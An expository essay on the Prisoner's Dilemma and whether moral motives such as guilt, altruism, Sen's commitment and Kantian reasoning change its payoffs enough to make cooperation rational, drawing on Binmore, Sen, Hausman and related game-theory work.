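# Morality and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

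## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the moral way out of it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. It is a "game" in the sense used in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists, political scientists, biologists and moral philosophers all use the dilemma as the simplest model of how people who each pursue their own interest can reach a result when they would all prefer a different one.

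In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Silence counts as cooperation with the other prisoner, and confession as defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) adds a more everyday case. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would rather have two caps than one. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they swapped. Ordinary trade therefore poses the same dilemma when nothing guarantees that the other side will deliver.

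### The game in numbers

Each player can receive one of four payoffs. T (the temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (the reward) for both cooperating, P (the punishment) for both defecting, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, the first number goes to the player who chooses the row and the second to the player who chooses the column.

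| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, which is what game theorists mean when they say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Since the table is symmetric, defection dominates for Column too.

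Row can work out that defecting is better from Row's own four payoffs, without predicting Column's choice, trusting Column, or knowing what Column stands to gain. For the same reason, talk alone does not help. If Column promises to cooperate, Row still does better by defecting, whether Column keeps the promise or breaks it.

The concept of a Nash equilibrium leads to the same result. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator could go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Under mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so this is the game's only equilibrium.

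Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3, so both would prefer it, but neither can bring it about alone.

So far only the order of the four numbers has mattered, but their sizes matter once a player cares about what happens to the other. With these numbers, if the other player cooperates, switching from defection to cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. If the other defects, it lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4. The other player always gains more than the cooperator loses, so the joint total rises from 2 to 5 to 6 as first one player and then the other cooperates. This is not true of every Prisoner's Dilemma. With T = 10 and the rest unchanged, a lone defection would yield a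 total of 10, and two players who met often would do better by taking turns at exploiting each other than by cooperating every time. Some authors rule such cases out by requiring that R be at least the average of T and S, which is 2.5 with the original numbers.

### Where it came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that hired mathematicians to think about military strategy. To find out whether real people end up at the Nash equilibrium, they had two colleagues play a version with unequal payoffs a hundred times for pennies. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that the players earned 40 cents and 65 cents, whereas equilibrium play in every round would have earned them nothing and 50 cents, and steady cooperation 50 cents and a dollar. Their play was well away from equilibrium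 but short of full cooperation.

Flood and Dresher took the result of their experiment as evidence against the equilibrium theory. Nash, who saw a draft, disagreed because a hundred rounds between the same two people make one long game, in which the players can threaten and respond to each other, rather than a hundred trials of the one-round game. He suggested rotating the partners and not telling players what the others had chosen until the end. His objection is a good one, and a result from a single pair of players could not have settled much anyway.

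The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prisoner story in May 1950 for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In his one-page handout, a prisoner who confesses alone receives a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two; if both confess, each pays one, and if neither does, both go free. Tucker titled the page "A Two-Person Dilemma". *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) notes that the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" does not appear on it, and traces the first published account to *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Luce and Raiffa already described the prisoner story as popular, so the name had probably spread by word of mouth. Raiffa had come across the same game independently in 1950. He later told Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that the paradox is that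 "two wise players do worse than two dumb players".

### The assurance game and Chicken

Small changes to the payoffs produce quite different games. Lower T from 5 to 2 and leave everything else alone:

| Assurance game | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row now does better by cooperating if Column cooperates (3 rather than 2) and by defecting if Column defects (1 rather than 0), so neither choice dominates. If players don't choose at random, there are two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer the first. This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can slip away and catch a hare alone.

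In the assurance game, cooperation is stable once the players reach it, but reaching it is difficult. *Co-ordinated contributions*, part of a study of shared resources by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, treats this difficulty as a problem of trust. One player may know that the other would prefer joint cooperation and still fear that the other won't cooperate. Each needs some confidence that the other will, though not complete certainty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting is better for each player no matter how confident they are that the other will cooperate.

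For the other game, go back to the original numbers and swap the two lowest, so that S = 1 and P = 0:

| Chicken | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other. The one who swerves looks like a coward, but if neither swerves, they crash. The best answer to a cooperator is still to defect (5 against 3), but the best answer to a defector is now to cooperate (1 against 0). Again leaving random choice aside, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and each player prefers to be the defector.

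### Many players

Most of the situations that make people care about the dilemma involve more than two parties. For example, ten boats might share a lake, with an agreed limit on each boat's catch. A crew that exceeds the limit earns an extra $100 that season, but it depletes the stock, which costs every crew $30, including its own. Whatever the other nine do, a crew comes out $70 ahead by overfishing. If all ten overfish, each gains $100 but loses $300 (ten times $30), leaving it $200 worse off than if they had all kept to the limit.

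Experimenters usually study this structure as a public goods game. Each player can keep a sum of money or put it into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all the players. The players face a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, because each dollar contributed then pays the group more than a dollar but pays the contributor less than a dollar. Restraint on the lake is like contributing $100 that is tripled to $300 and split among ten players, so that each of them, including the contributor, gets $30.

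The temptation to defect seems to grow with the size of the group. With a hundred boats and the same total damage of $300, a crew that overfishes bears only $3 of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Brennan and Brooks disagree. They hold that in realistic cases the temptation grows with the number of cooperators, not the size of the group, because one more contribution adds less when there is already plenty.

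Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the "tragedy of the commons" made famous the case of herdsmen who each add cattle to a shared pasture until it is ruined. *Competition and cooperation in natural resources exploitation*, by Bischi, Lamantia and Sbragia, describes the overuse of shared fisheries as basically a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which firms that each follow their dominant strategy deplete the stock and leave low profits for all. This is roughly right, but it depends on what counts as cooperating. In an example from the FAO's *The unregulated common property*, one boat on a fishing ground would earn $3, two would earn $2 each and three would earn $1 each. The total is highest with two boats, but the third owner still goes out because staying ashore would earn nothing. If cooperating meant staying ashore, nobody would earn anything when everyone cooperated, so it has to mean something like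 keeping to a share.

Not every commons is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The FAO's *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* argues that Chicken or a coordination game may fit some commons better. In a many-player Chicken, a player does better by cooperating when few others do, but not when most do, as with a leaking dyke that somebody has to mend. In a many-player assurance game, which is a type of coordination game, a player does better by cooperating only if enough others cooperate.

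### Three ways out

On the standard analysis, rational people who play exactly this game once will defect. Every proposal for getting them to cooperate therefore changes the game in some way.

One way out of the dilemma is outside enforcement. If the authorities fine each defector more than 2 points, T falls below R and P falls below S, and cooperation becomes the dominant choice. A fine between 1 and 2 points turns the game into Chicken. A binding contract can also secure cooperation. On the fishing ground with three boats, two owners could pay the third between $1 and $2 to stay ashore, and all three would gain. But someone has to detect breaches and enforce the penalty, and bargaining gets harder as the number of parties grows. People also misrepresent facts. For example, fishermen who expect a quota based on their past catches have a reason to misreport them.

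Repeating the game is another way out of the dilemma. If the same players expect to meet again, with no known last round, a defector may lose more from missed cooperation later than the 2 points gained now.

The remaining possibility is that the players come to want something different. Cooperating benefits the other person at one's own expense, yet both players prefer the result of two such sacrifices to the result of two selfish choices. The philosopher David Gauthier, among others, thought this revealed something important about morality. The FAO's *Moral norms and co-operation* distinguishes norms that constrain the pursuit of self-interest from norms that shape what people prefer and expect. A player under a constraint still wants the 5 but doesn't take it, while a player whose preferences have changed may no longer want it.

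To follow the second idea one has to keep two sets of numbers apart. Material payoffs are what each player gets in money, prison years or offspring, before any moral concern enters. Utilities represent a player's preferences over the outcomes with every motive counted, moral ones included. Experimenters ran into the difference early. Roth describes a 1954 report by Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering, whose subjects often agreed on equal splits in symmetric games; the four recommended lopsided games in future, so that no division would look obviously fair. As Roth reads them, a sense of fairness can outweigh the money on offer, and then the subjects are playing a different game from the one the experimenter designed. (Whether the word "dilemma" still applies to such people is a matter of dispute.)

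Suppose the material payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Row so dislikes exploiting a cooperator that the outcome paying 5 is worth only 2 to Row. Row's utilities are now those of the assurance game. If Column has changed in the same way, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. But if Column still maximizes only Column's own material payoff, defection still dominates for Column. Row, who knows this, does better by defecting too, and each gets 1, as two selfish players would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the dilemma remains when defection dominates for only one of the two players, as long as the other knows it.

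The first question about the moral way out is whether moral motives can change people's preferences enough that they choose mutual cooperation. The second is whether everyone needs such motives, or whether in a larger group some moral members could be enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the selfish ones too.

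## Whether a moral person is still in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Many game theorists would say that the Row who dislikes exploiting people, and prefers mutual cooperation to taking the 5, was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. On their view, the numbers in a game's table are utilities, which already reflect everything a player cares about. If Row cares about Column, or about keeping promises, then 5 was the wrong number for exploiting Column, and the right numbers describe a different game. It would follow that morality cannot solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, because anyone it moves to cooperate is not in one.

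### The argument from definition

Ken Binmore, a British economist and game theorist, has pressed this objection for decades. He relies on the theory of revealed preference, which treats preferences as a summary of what a person chooses or would choose and makes no claim about what goes on in their head. In *Game Theory*, Binmore (2007) starts by deriving the payoffs from the players' choices. Suppose Alice knows that Bob has already cooperated, so she doesn't have to predict his choice. If she would defect, the modeller gives her a higher payoff for defecting against a cooperator than for cooperating with one. If she would also defect knowing that Bob has defected, the modeller gives defecting the higher payoff in that case too.

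Those two answers make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma for Alice. Defection dominates for her, so she will defect even without knowing what the other player will do. If she would cooperate with someone she knew would cooperate, then, in Binmore's words, "she wouldn't be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma".

This argument does not assume that Alice is selfish. Binmore follows David Hume in holding that reason does not determine what people should want, so a saint has utilities just as a miser does. Any reason a critic gives for cooperating, such as a promise, a friendship, or the guilt of betraying someone, is counted in a player's utilities before the analysis starts. If T > R > P > S still holds once all these reasons are counted, there is no further moral reason to cooperate.

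Critics complain that this makes the case for defecting a tautology. Binmore replies that 2 + 2 = 4 is also a tautology, and nobody ignores it for that reason. That is fair, but a tautology about Alice doesn't show how many people are like her.

Binmore uses the same argument against Immanuel Kant, who told people to act only on maxims they could will to be a universal law. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, compares this with a question his mother used to ask, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" As a child, he silently answered that he was not everybody. The Kantian question compares the 3 that Row gets if everyone cooperates with the 1 that Row gets if everyone defects. But Row controls only Row's own choice. Cooperating gives Row 3 rather than 5 if Column cooperates, and 0 rather than 1 if Column defects. Kant's test therefore fails to show that reason alone requires cooperation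 here. Someone could still care a good deal about what would happen if everyone acted as they do, but then their utilities would differ from the money payoffs.

### Preferences that no choice reveals

The weak point in Binmore's argument is the premise that players' choices define their payoffs. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees that players in a true one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should defect, but denies that their choices could define their payoffs, because players choose strategies, not outcomes. Row can cooperate or defect, but can never choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, because the outcome also depends on Column's choice. Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose and Elizabeth decides whether to accept. Darcy would rather she accepted than refused,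 but none of his choices could reveal this preference, since the decision is hers.

Binmore can reply that he is asking what Alice would do outside the game if she knew Bob's move. Lehtinen objects that this changes the situation, because players in the real game don't know each other's moves. And if choices that the players never face count as evidence, then so does the choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, where Alice would of course choose mutual cooperation.

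*Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (Hausman, 2015) replaces revealed preference with a view of preferences as states of mind that combine with beliefs to explain choices. The utilities in a game stand for "total subjective comparative evaluations", which rank the outcomes by taking into account everything that matters to the player. Hausman's later chapter on economic method, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, defends the same view for economics in general.

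The definitional objection still holds after this change. Let p be the probability Row assigns to Column cooperating. If 5, 3, 1 and 0 are Row's utilities with all motives counted, defecting has an expected utility of 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, and cooperating has an expected utility of 3p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is at least 1 whatever Row believes. So a player who maximizes expected utility defects, even if preferences aren't defined by choices.

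The argument now assumes that the player maximizes, which is not true by definition. Lehtinen finds this premise very compelling but points out that a person in a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma could still cooperate by choosing irrationally. Cooperation alone therefore does not show whether a person has moral preferences or is making a mistake.

### The dilemma in money

The usual reply to the objection is that "Prisoner's Dilemma" refers to the material payoffs, and that moral motives affect how those payoffs translate into utilities. Many economists already use the term this way. CORE Econ's textbook *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, for example, says that people often cooperate in prisoners' dilemma games and offers altruism as one explanation. It describes an altruist as someone whose utility depends on other people's payoffs as well as their own. That description would make no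 sense if "payoffs" already meant utilities.

One of Binmore's own examples shows how little the definition of "Prisoner's Dilemma" matters here. Alice and Bob each have access to a pot of money, and each can either give the other $2 from it or pocket $1. If both give, each ends up with $2, and if both take, each gets $1. If only one gives, the taker gets $3 and the giver gets nothing. For people who care only about money, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose Alice learns that Bob has given and still prefers to give, ending up with $2 when she could have had $3. Binmore would say that she is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while CORE Econ would say that she is in one and has social preferences, but they agree about the dollar amounts, what Alice wants and what she will do.

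Defining the game by material payoffs is more convenient for studying whether morality helps people cooperate. For any given set of choices, the players' motives don't affect the prison terms a prosecutor sets or the size of the catch from a lake, so one can hold the situation fixed and ask what happens as motives change. If the game is defined by utilities, every change in motives also changes the game.

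The prisoner story makes it easy to confuse prison years with utilities. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on an online discussion forum, observes that people feel some compassion for the accomplice, so "successful" backstabbing is worth less to them than the short prison sentence suggests. A reader who thinks the prisoners ought to stay silent may be picturing two friends, whose utilities differ from those in the table.

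Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, raises an objection to moral utilities that matters more than the dispute over names. Some utility function will fit any consistent behaviour, so saying that people cooperated because they put a high value on cooperating tells us only that they cooperated. The explanation is useful if utilities fitted to one situation predict what the same people do in another, but Binmore doubts that economists have managed this. He accepts that people care about each other, and thinks that most will make small sacrifices for strangers and a few will sometimes make large ones. He disagrees with the economists who fit such utilities about how strong these motives are and whether they last as people gain experience, which experiments can test.

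### Sen's three rankings

In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (Sen, 1974), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had treated moral motives as changes in how a person ranks the four outcomes. He compared three possible rankings. In the table, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and each pair gives the person's own action first, so DC means defecting while the other person cooperates.

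| Ranking | From best to worst | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | DC, CC, DD, CD | Defect | Defect |
| Assurance game | CC, DC, DD, CD | Cooperate | Defect |
| Other-regarding | CC, CD, DC, DD | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The assurance ranking differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking by a single swap, with mutual cooperation now above successful exploitation. The other-regarding ranking is much more demanding. Someone who holds it would rather be exploited than exploit, and cooperates whatever the other does. (Strictly, that last result needs less than Sen put in. A person who ranks CC above DC and CD above DD will always cooperate, even if they would still rather exploit than be exploited.)

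So far this is the familiar point that people with different preferences are playing a different game, and Binmore could accept all of it. Sen then considered two prisoners who keep the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, so each dislikes prison and would gladly go free at the other's expense. If both act as if they had the other-regarding ranking, both stay silent, and each gets the second-best outcome by their real ranking (3 in the numbers used earlier). If both act on their real ranking, each gets the third-best (1). People can therefore do better by their own selfish preferences when none of them acts on those preferences.

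The gain depends on both prisoners doing this. If only one acts on the other-regarding ranking, that prisoner gets the worst outcome, and a prisoner whose partner acts on it would do even better by confessing. Sen concluded that people should encourage one another to hold the moral rankings or to act as if they did. Whether a rational individual should make the change without waiting for others is a separate problem, and Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds Sen's view on it unclear.

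Sen also proposed that a morality could be a ranking of these rankings. A moral view might put the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking next and the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking last. In *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) he called such an ordering a meta-ranking, and Daniel Little (2012), in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, quotes his phrase "rankings of preference rankings". A smoker who wishes they enjoyed smoking less, for example, has a preference about their preferences. Two prisoners may both want to go free at the other's expense, and a single ranking of outcomes cannot show that one sees nothing wrong with wanting this while the other wishes they didn't want it.

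### Whether the conflict is still there

In the main early criticism, *Rationality and morality* (1977), the moral philosopher Kurt Baier argued that changing the pattern of preferences does not remove the clash between individual rationality and what is best for the individual or for society. He thought Sen's moral ordering leaves the conflict between individual and social optimality unchanged and adds a new one between rationality and what is best for the individual.

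Both charges could be true in this game. No change in Row's preferences can alter the material payoffs, so under the other-regarding ranking Row's best material result is still 5, while the highest joint total still comes from mutual cooperation, which gives Row 3. The new conflict arises if Column defects, because Row's ranking then makes it rational for Row to cooperate and get 0 when defecting would have given 1.

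Sen (1977) answered Baier in *Rationality and morality: A reply*, published in the same volume of the journal *Erkenntnis*. He had already granted much of the criticism in his "as if" proposal of 1974. There he kept the original ranking, including its conflict, and claimed only that two people who act on a different ranking will both do better by the original one. Baier's point is damaging if Sen meant to abolish the conflict between a person's own good and the common good, but much less so if he meant to explain how people who feel that conflict might still cooperate.

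Macintosh raises a different objection to the "as if" proposal. Someone who keeps the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking for outcomes and adds a moral ranking for actions would prefer DC to CC by the first ranking and CC to DC by the second. Treating the moral ranking as stronger doesn't help, because in a combined list, with the four moral preferences above the four original ones, mutual cooperation appears in both first and sixth place. Macintosh concludes that such a person is "conflicted, not moral", and that a moral agent would need to replace the old ranking altogether.

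This seems too quick, because two lists contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. A list of how well off Row would be in each outcome can differ from a list of what Row is prepared to do, and Sen said explicitly that the ordering of a person's welfare need not match the ordering their choices reveal. Still, Macintosh has found where Sen's proposal is unclear. If Row reliably acts on the moral list, it is fair to ask why the other list should count as Row's preference at all.

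### Sympathy and commitment

Sen gave his fullest answer in *Rational Fools*, which attacks the idea, found in the work of the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, that people act only from self-interest. He distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's condition affects one's own welfare, as when someone feels sick at hearing about torture and acts partly to stop feeling that way. In commitment, someone may feel no worse off for knowing about the torture but think it wrong and be ready to do something about it. In the clearest cases, they choose an act that they expect to leave them worse off than an available alternative. Sen described such choices as counterpreferential.

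He illustrated the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since that is the apple he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other's enjoyment pleased him, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners, even though he wanted the large one.

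In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a sympathetic Row would feel bad about leaving Column with 0. Once that feeling counts, the outcome that pays Row 5 may be worth less to Row than mutual cooperation. In that case Row's utilities no longer have the Prisoner's Dilemma order, as Binmore says. A committed Row would be happier with the 5 and would feel no guilt about it, but cooperates because exploiting people is wrong. If "preference" means a ranking by welfare, this Row is a moral person who is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates anyway.

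Lehtinen reports Binmore's response that both sympathy and commitment belong in the payoffs. Sen instead widened his claim, as Mark Peacock describes in the *Conclusion* to a book on Sen. At first, commitment meant that a person's goals could include things other than their own welfare. Later Sen denied "self-goal choice", the assumption that people always choose to pursue their own goals, whatever those are. Peacock finds Sen's language for this strikingly close to his language for acting on an "as if" ranking. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, holds that a person can follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. On this account, a prisoner could stay silent because that is the rule between partners, without having made the partner's freedom a personal goal.

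Philip Pettit, a philosopher who wrote in the same journal issue, agreed that commitment can change a person's goals, so that someone who comes to care about honesty will act differently. But Pettit could not accept that a person might act intentionally while pursuing no goal of their own. On this view, if Row cooperates in order to keep to a rule, then keeping to the rule is one of Row's goals. This is persuasive as an account of intentional action, but it depends on letting almost anything count as a goal. One defence of Sen appeals to shared goals. A member of a boat's crew may act on what the crew is trying to do, and it would be odd to call this one sailor's private goal.

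In the same issue, Hausman objected mainly to Sen's vocabulary. Sen used "preference" sometimes for a ranking by welfare and sometimes for whatever guides choice, and Hausman wanted economists to keep the word for a total ranking that counts every consideration. Commitment then helps shape a person's preferences, so it cannot go against them. A committed Row prefers mutual cooperation to the 5, but also believes that the 5 would have been better for Row. That description keeps everything Sen observed about self-sacrifice and gives up only the word "counterpreferential". It also fits game theory better, since we cannot predict what Row will do from a ranking that leaves out some of Row's motives. Sen's deeper claim about goals is harder to dismiss, but it does not affect whether a prisoner stays silent.

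### What is true by definition

If utilities reflect every motive, some of the disputed claims are true by definition. Nobody whose utilities have the order T > R > P > S prefers to cooperate, and anyone who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one has utilities of a different order. In Hausman's vocabulary, it is also true by definition that no one acts against their total preference. We cannot infer from any of this whether the crews on a lake will keep to their limits.

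The claim that rational players maximize expected utility is a standard for judging choices, not a definition or a description of how people behave. Those who reject it have to argue against it rather than just call the game something other than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

It is an empirical question whether people who face Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in money or prison years rank the outcomes in the same order as those payoffs, and whether their moral motives hold up when cooperating requires a greater sacrifice. Knowing that they are unselfish would not settle whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the members of a group who each rationally pursue their goals, selfish or not, may all achieve less than if they had not.

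With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row will cooperate with a cooperator only if a moral motive adds more than 2 points to the value Row puts on cooperating, and with a defector only if it adds more than 1.

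## How each moral motive changes the payoffs

A moral motive has to outweigh the gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − R, and the gain from defecting against a defector, P − S. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, calls the first greed or temptation and the second fear or risk.

Economists represent a moral motive by a payoff transformation, a rule that turns material payoffs into utilities. The resulting game depends on whether the motive outweighs the material gain from defecting, which is T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. If it outweighs neither gain, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it outweighs only P − S, the game becomes Chicken, and if it outweighs only T − R, an assurance game. If it outweighs both, cooperation is dominant.

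Each two-by-two table below shows only Row's utilities. Column has the same motive to the same degree, so Column's utilities mirror Row's. Exactly at a threshold, Row is indifferent between the two choices.

### A felt cost of defecting

The simplest moral motive is a dislike of defecting itself. Suppose Row feels guilt worth g points after defecting, whatever Column does. Row's utility is then the material payoff, minus g if Row defected.

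| Felt cost g | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Row defects | 5 − g | 1 − g |

Row cooperates with a cooperator if g ≥ T − R = 2, and with a defector if g ≥ P − S = 1. With g = 1.5, Row would still exploit a cooperator (3.5 against 3) but would no longer defect against a defector (−0.5 against 0), so the game is Chicken. If g is above 2, cooperation is dominant. A fine of g for defecting would produce the same table.

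*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews several models of this kind. In James Andreoni's model of "warm glow", people get utility from the act of giving itself. A warm glow of g for cooperating has the same effect here as guilt of g for defecting, because only the difference between the two choices matters. Raúl López-Pérez instead assumes a norm that specifies the right action at each point in a game, and a player who departs from it feels guilt or shame. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) emphasizes personal norms, which are a person's own standards of right and wrong rather than what other people do or approve of. Someone with such a norm would lose utility by violating it even if nobody could find out.

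The cost can vary from case to case. Steven Levitt and John List let it depend on the harm done to others, society's norms and how closely other people are watching. They also assume that the harm grows with what the player takes. If guilt cancels half of whatever a defector receives, for example, exploiting a cooperator is worth 2.5 to Row, less than the 3 from cooperating, but defecting against a defector is worth 0.5, more than the 0 from cooperating. This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, whereas a fixed cost could only turn it into Chicken or make cooperation dominant.

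Fines and guilt both lower the payoff for defecting, but a fine can also reduce guilt. Capraro and colleagues describe a model by Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg in which people compare their effort with a moral ideal they work out for themselves. Suppose an organisation charges people who don't contribute a fee that covers the missing contribution, but is low enough that they would rather pay it than give up their free time. Their ideal effort then drops to zero, because they can leave the job to the organisation. Similarly, a fishing crew might come to see a fine as the price of a bigger catch and stop feeling guilty about taking it.

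### Altruism

Capraro and colleagues credit the simplest formula for altruism to John Ledyard:

utility = own payoff + a × other's payoff

The altruism weight a is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for someone who counts both payoffs equally. A negative weight would mean spite.

| Altruism weight a | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| Row defects | 5 | 1 + a |

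Row cooperates with a cooperator if 3 + 3a ≥ 5, which means a ≥ 2/3. Row cooperates with a defector if 5a ≥ 1 + a, which means a ≥ 1/4. In general, the thresholds are (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector. Each threshold is the amount Row gives up by cooperating, divided by the amount Column gains. Row gives up 2 and Column gains 3 when Row cooperates with a cooperator, while Row gives up 1 and Column gains 4 when Row cooperates with a defector.

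When a is between 1/4 and 2/3, the game is therefore Chicken. With a = 0.5, Row's utilities are 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 4.5 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 for cooperating alone and 1.5 for mutual defection. This moderately altruistic player exploits cooperators and gives way to defectors, which is not how people usually picture a moral person. Row gives way because cooperating with a defector lowers Row's own material payoff by only 1 and raises the other player's by 4.

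Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant, though Row has Sen's other-regarding ranking only if a is greater than 1.

Now let R = 4 and P = 2, and keep T = 5 and S = 0. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the thresholds have changed places. It now takes a weight of only 1/4 to cooperate with a cooperator, and 2/3 to cooperate with a defector. The same person with a = 0.5 has these utilities:

| a = 0.5, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 | Column cooperates | Column defects |
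|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6 | 2.5 |
| Row defects | 5 | 3 |

This is an assurance game. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, use both sets of payoffs, with every number doubled, and get the same thresholds. Intermediate altruism leads to Chicken when T − R (greed) is greater than P − S (fear), and to an assurance game when it is smaller. Even when two people's material payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, one therefore has to know both how altruistic they are and whether greed or fear is larger to tell which game they are playing.

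Ordinary altruism takes no account of what the other person is like. David Levine, whose model Capraro and colleagues also describe, lets each player's effective weight depend on the other's altruism:

effective weight = (own a + λ × other's a) / (1 + λ)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a player responds to the other's character. With λ = 1, the effective weight is the average of the two players' weights. Two players who each have a = 0.8 keep an effective weight of 0.8 towards each other, so with the original payoffs cooperation is dominant for both. If one of them meets a selfish player, the altruist's effective weight falls to 0.4 and the selfish player's rises to 0.4. With both weights at 0.4, the altruist would defect against a cooperator, and the game becomes Chicken.

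### Altruism about proportions

Someone might care about other people's gains and losses as proportions of what they have. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) apply the altruism weight to the logarithm of each payoff. They want to design objectives for software agents that learn by trial and error, and they borrow a standard called proportional fairness from telecommunications. They object to maximizing a plain total because it can require extreme sacrifices. For example, it could imply that a healthy person should give a kidney to a stranger who would gain more from it than the donor loses.

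The utility is now log(own payoff) + a × log(other's payoff). Row cooperates with a cooperator if a ≥ (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). The same reasoning gives a threshold of (log P − log S)/(log T − log P) against a defector. Since zero has no logarithm, S has to be positive. Adding 1 to each of the original payoffs gives 6, 4, 2 and 1, and the following utilities in natural logarithms:

| Altruism on logarithms | Column cooperates | Column defects |
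|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1.39 + 1.39a | 1.79a |
| Row defects | 1.79 | 0.69 + 0.69a |

The thresholds are about 0.29 against a cooperator and 0.63 against a defector, and values between them now produce an assurance game. In proportional terms, defecting against a cooperator gives Row a modest gain of half, from 4 to 6, but does Column more harm, cutting its payoff by three quarters, from 4 to 1. Cooperating with a defector triples Column's payoff but halves Row's.

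This reversal depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 10 to each payoff instead of 1 changes the thresholds to 0.55 and 0.31, and the range between them leads to Chicken again. Adding a constant does not affect ordinary altruism. The logarithmic version is therefore informative only when the payoffs have a natural zero, as a person's total income does, and not when they are points on an arbitrary scale.

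### The Kantian weight

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, model a person who cares about doing what would be right if everyone did it. This player gives no weight to the other's payoff. Row instead considers what Row would get if Column made the same choice, and gives this imagined payoff a weight κ (the Greek letter kappa) between 0 and 1:

utility = (1 − κ) × actual payoff + κ × own payoff if both chose as Row does

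| Kantian weight κ | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 | 3κ |
| Row defects | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

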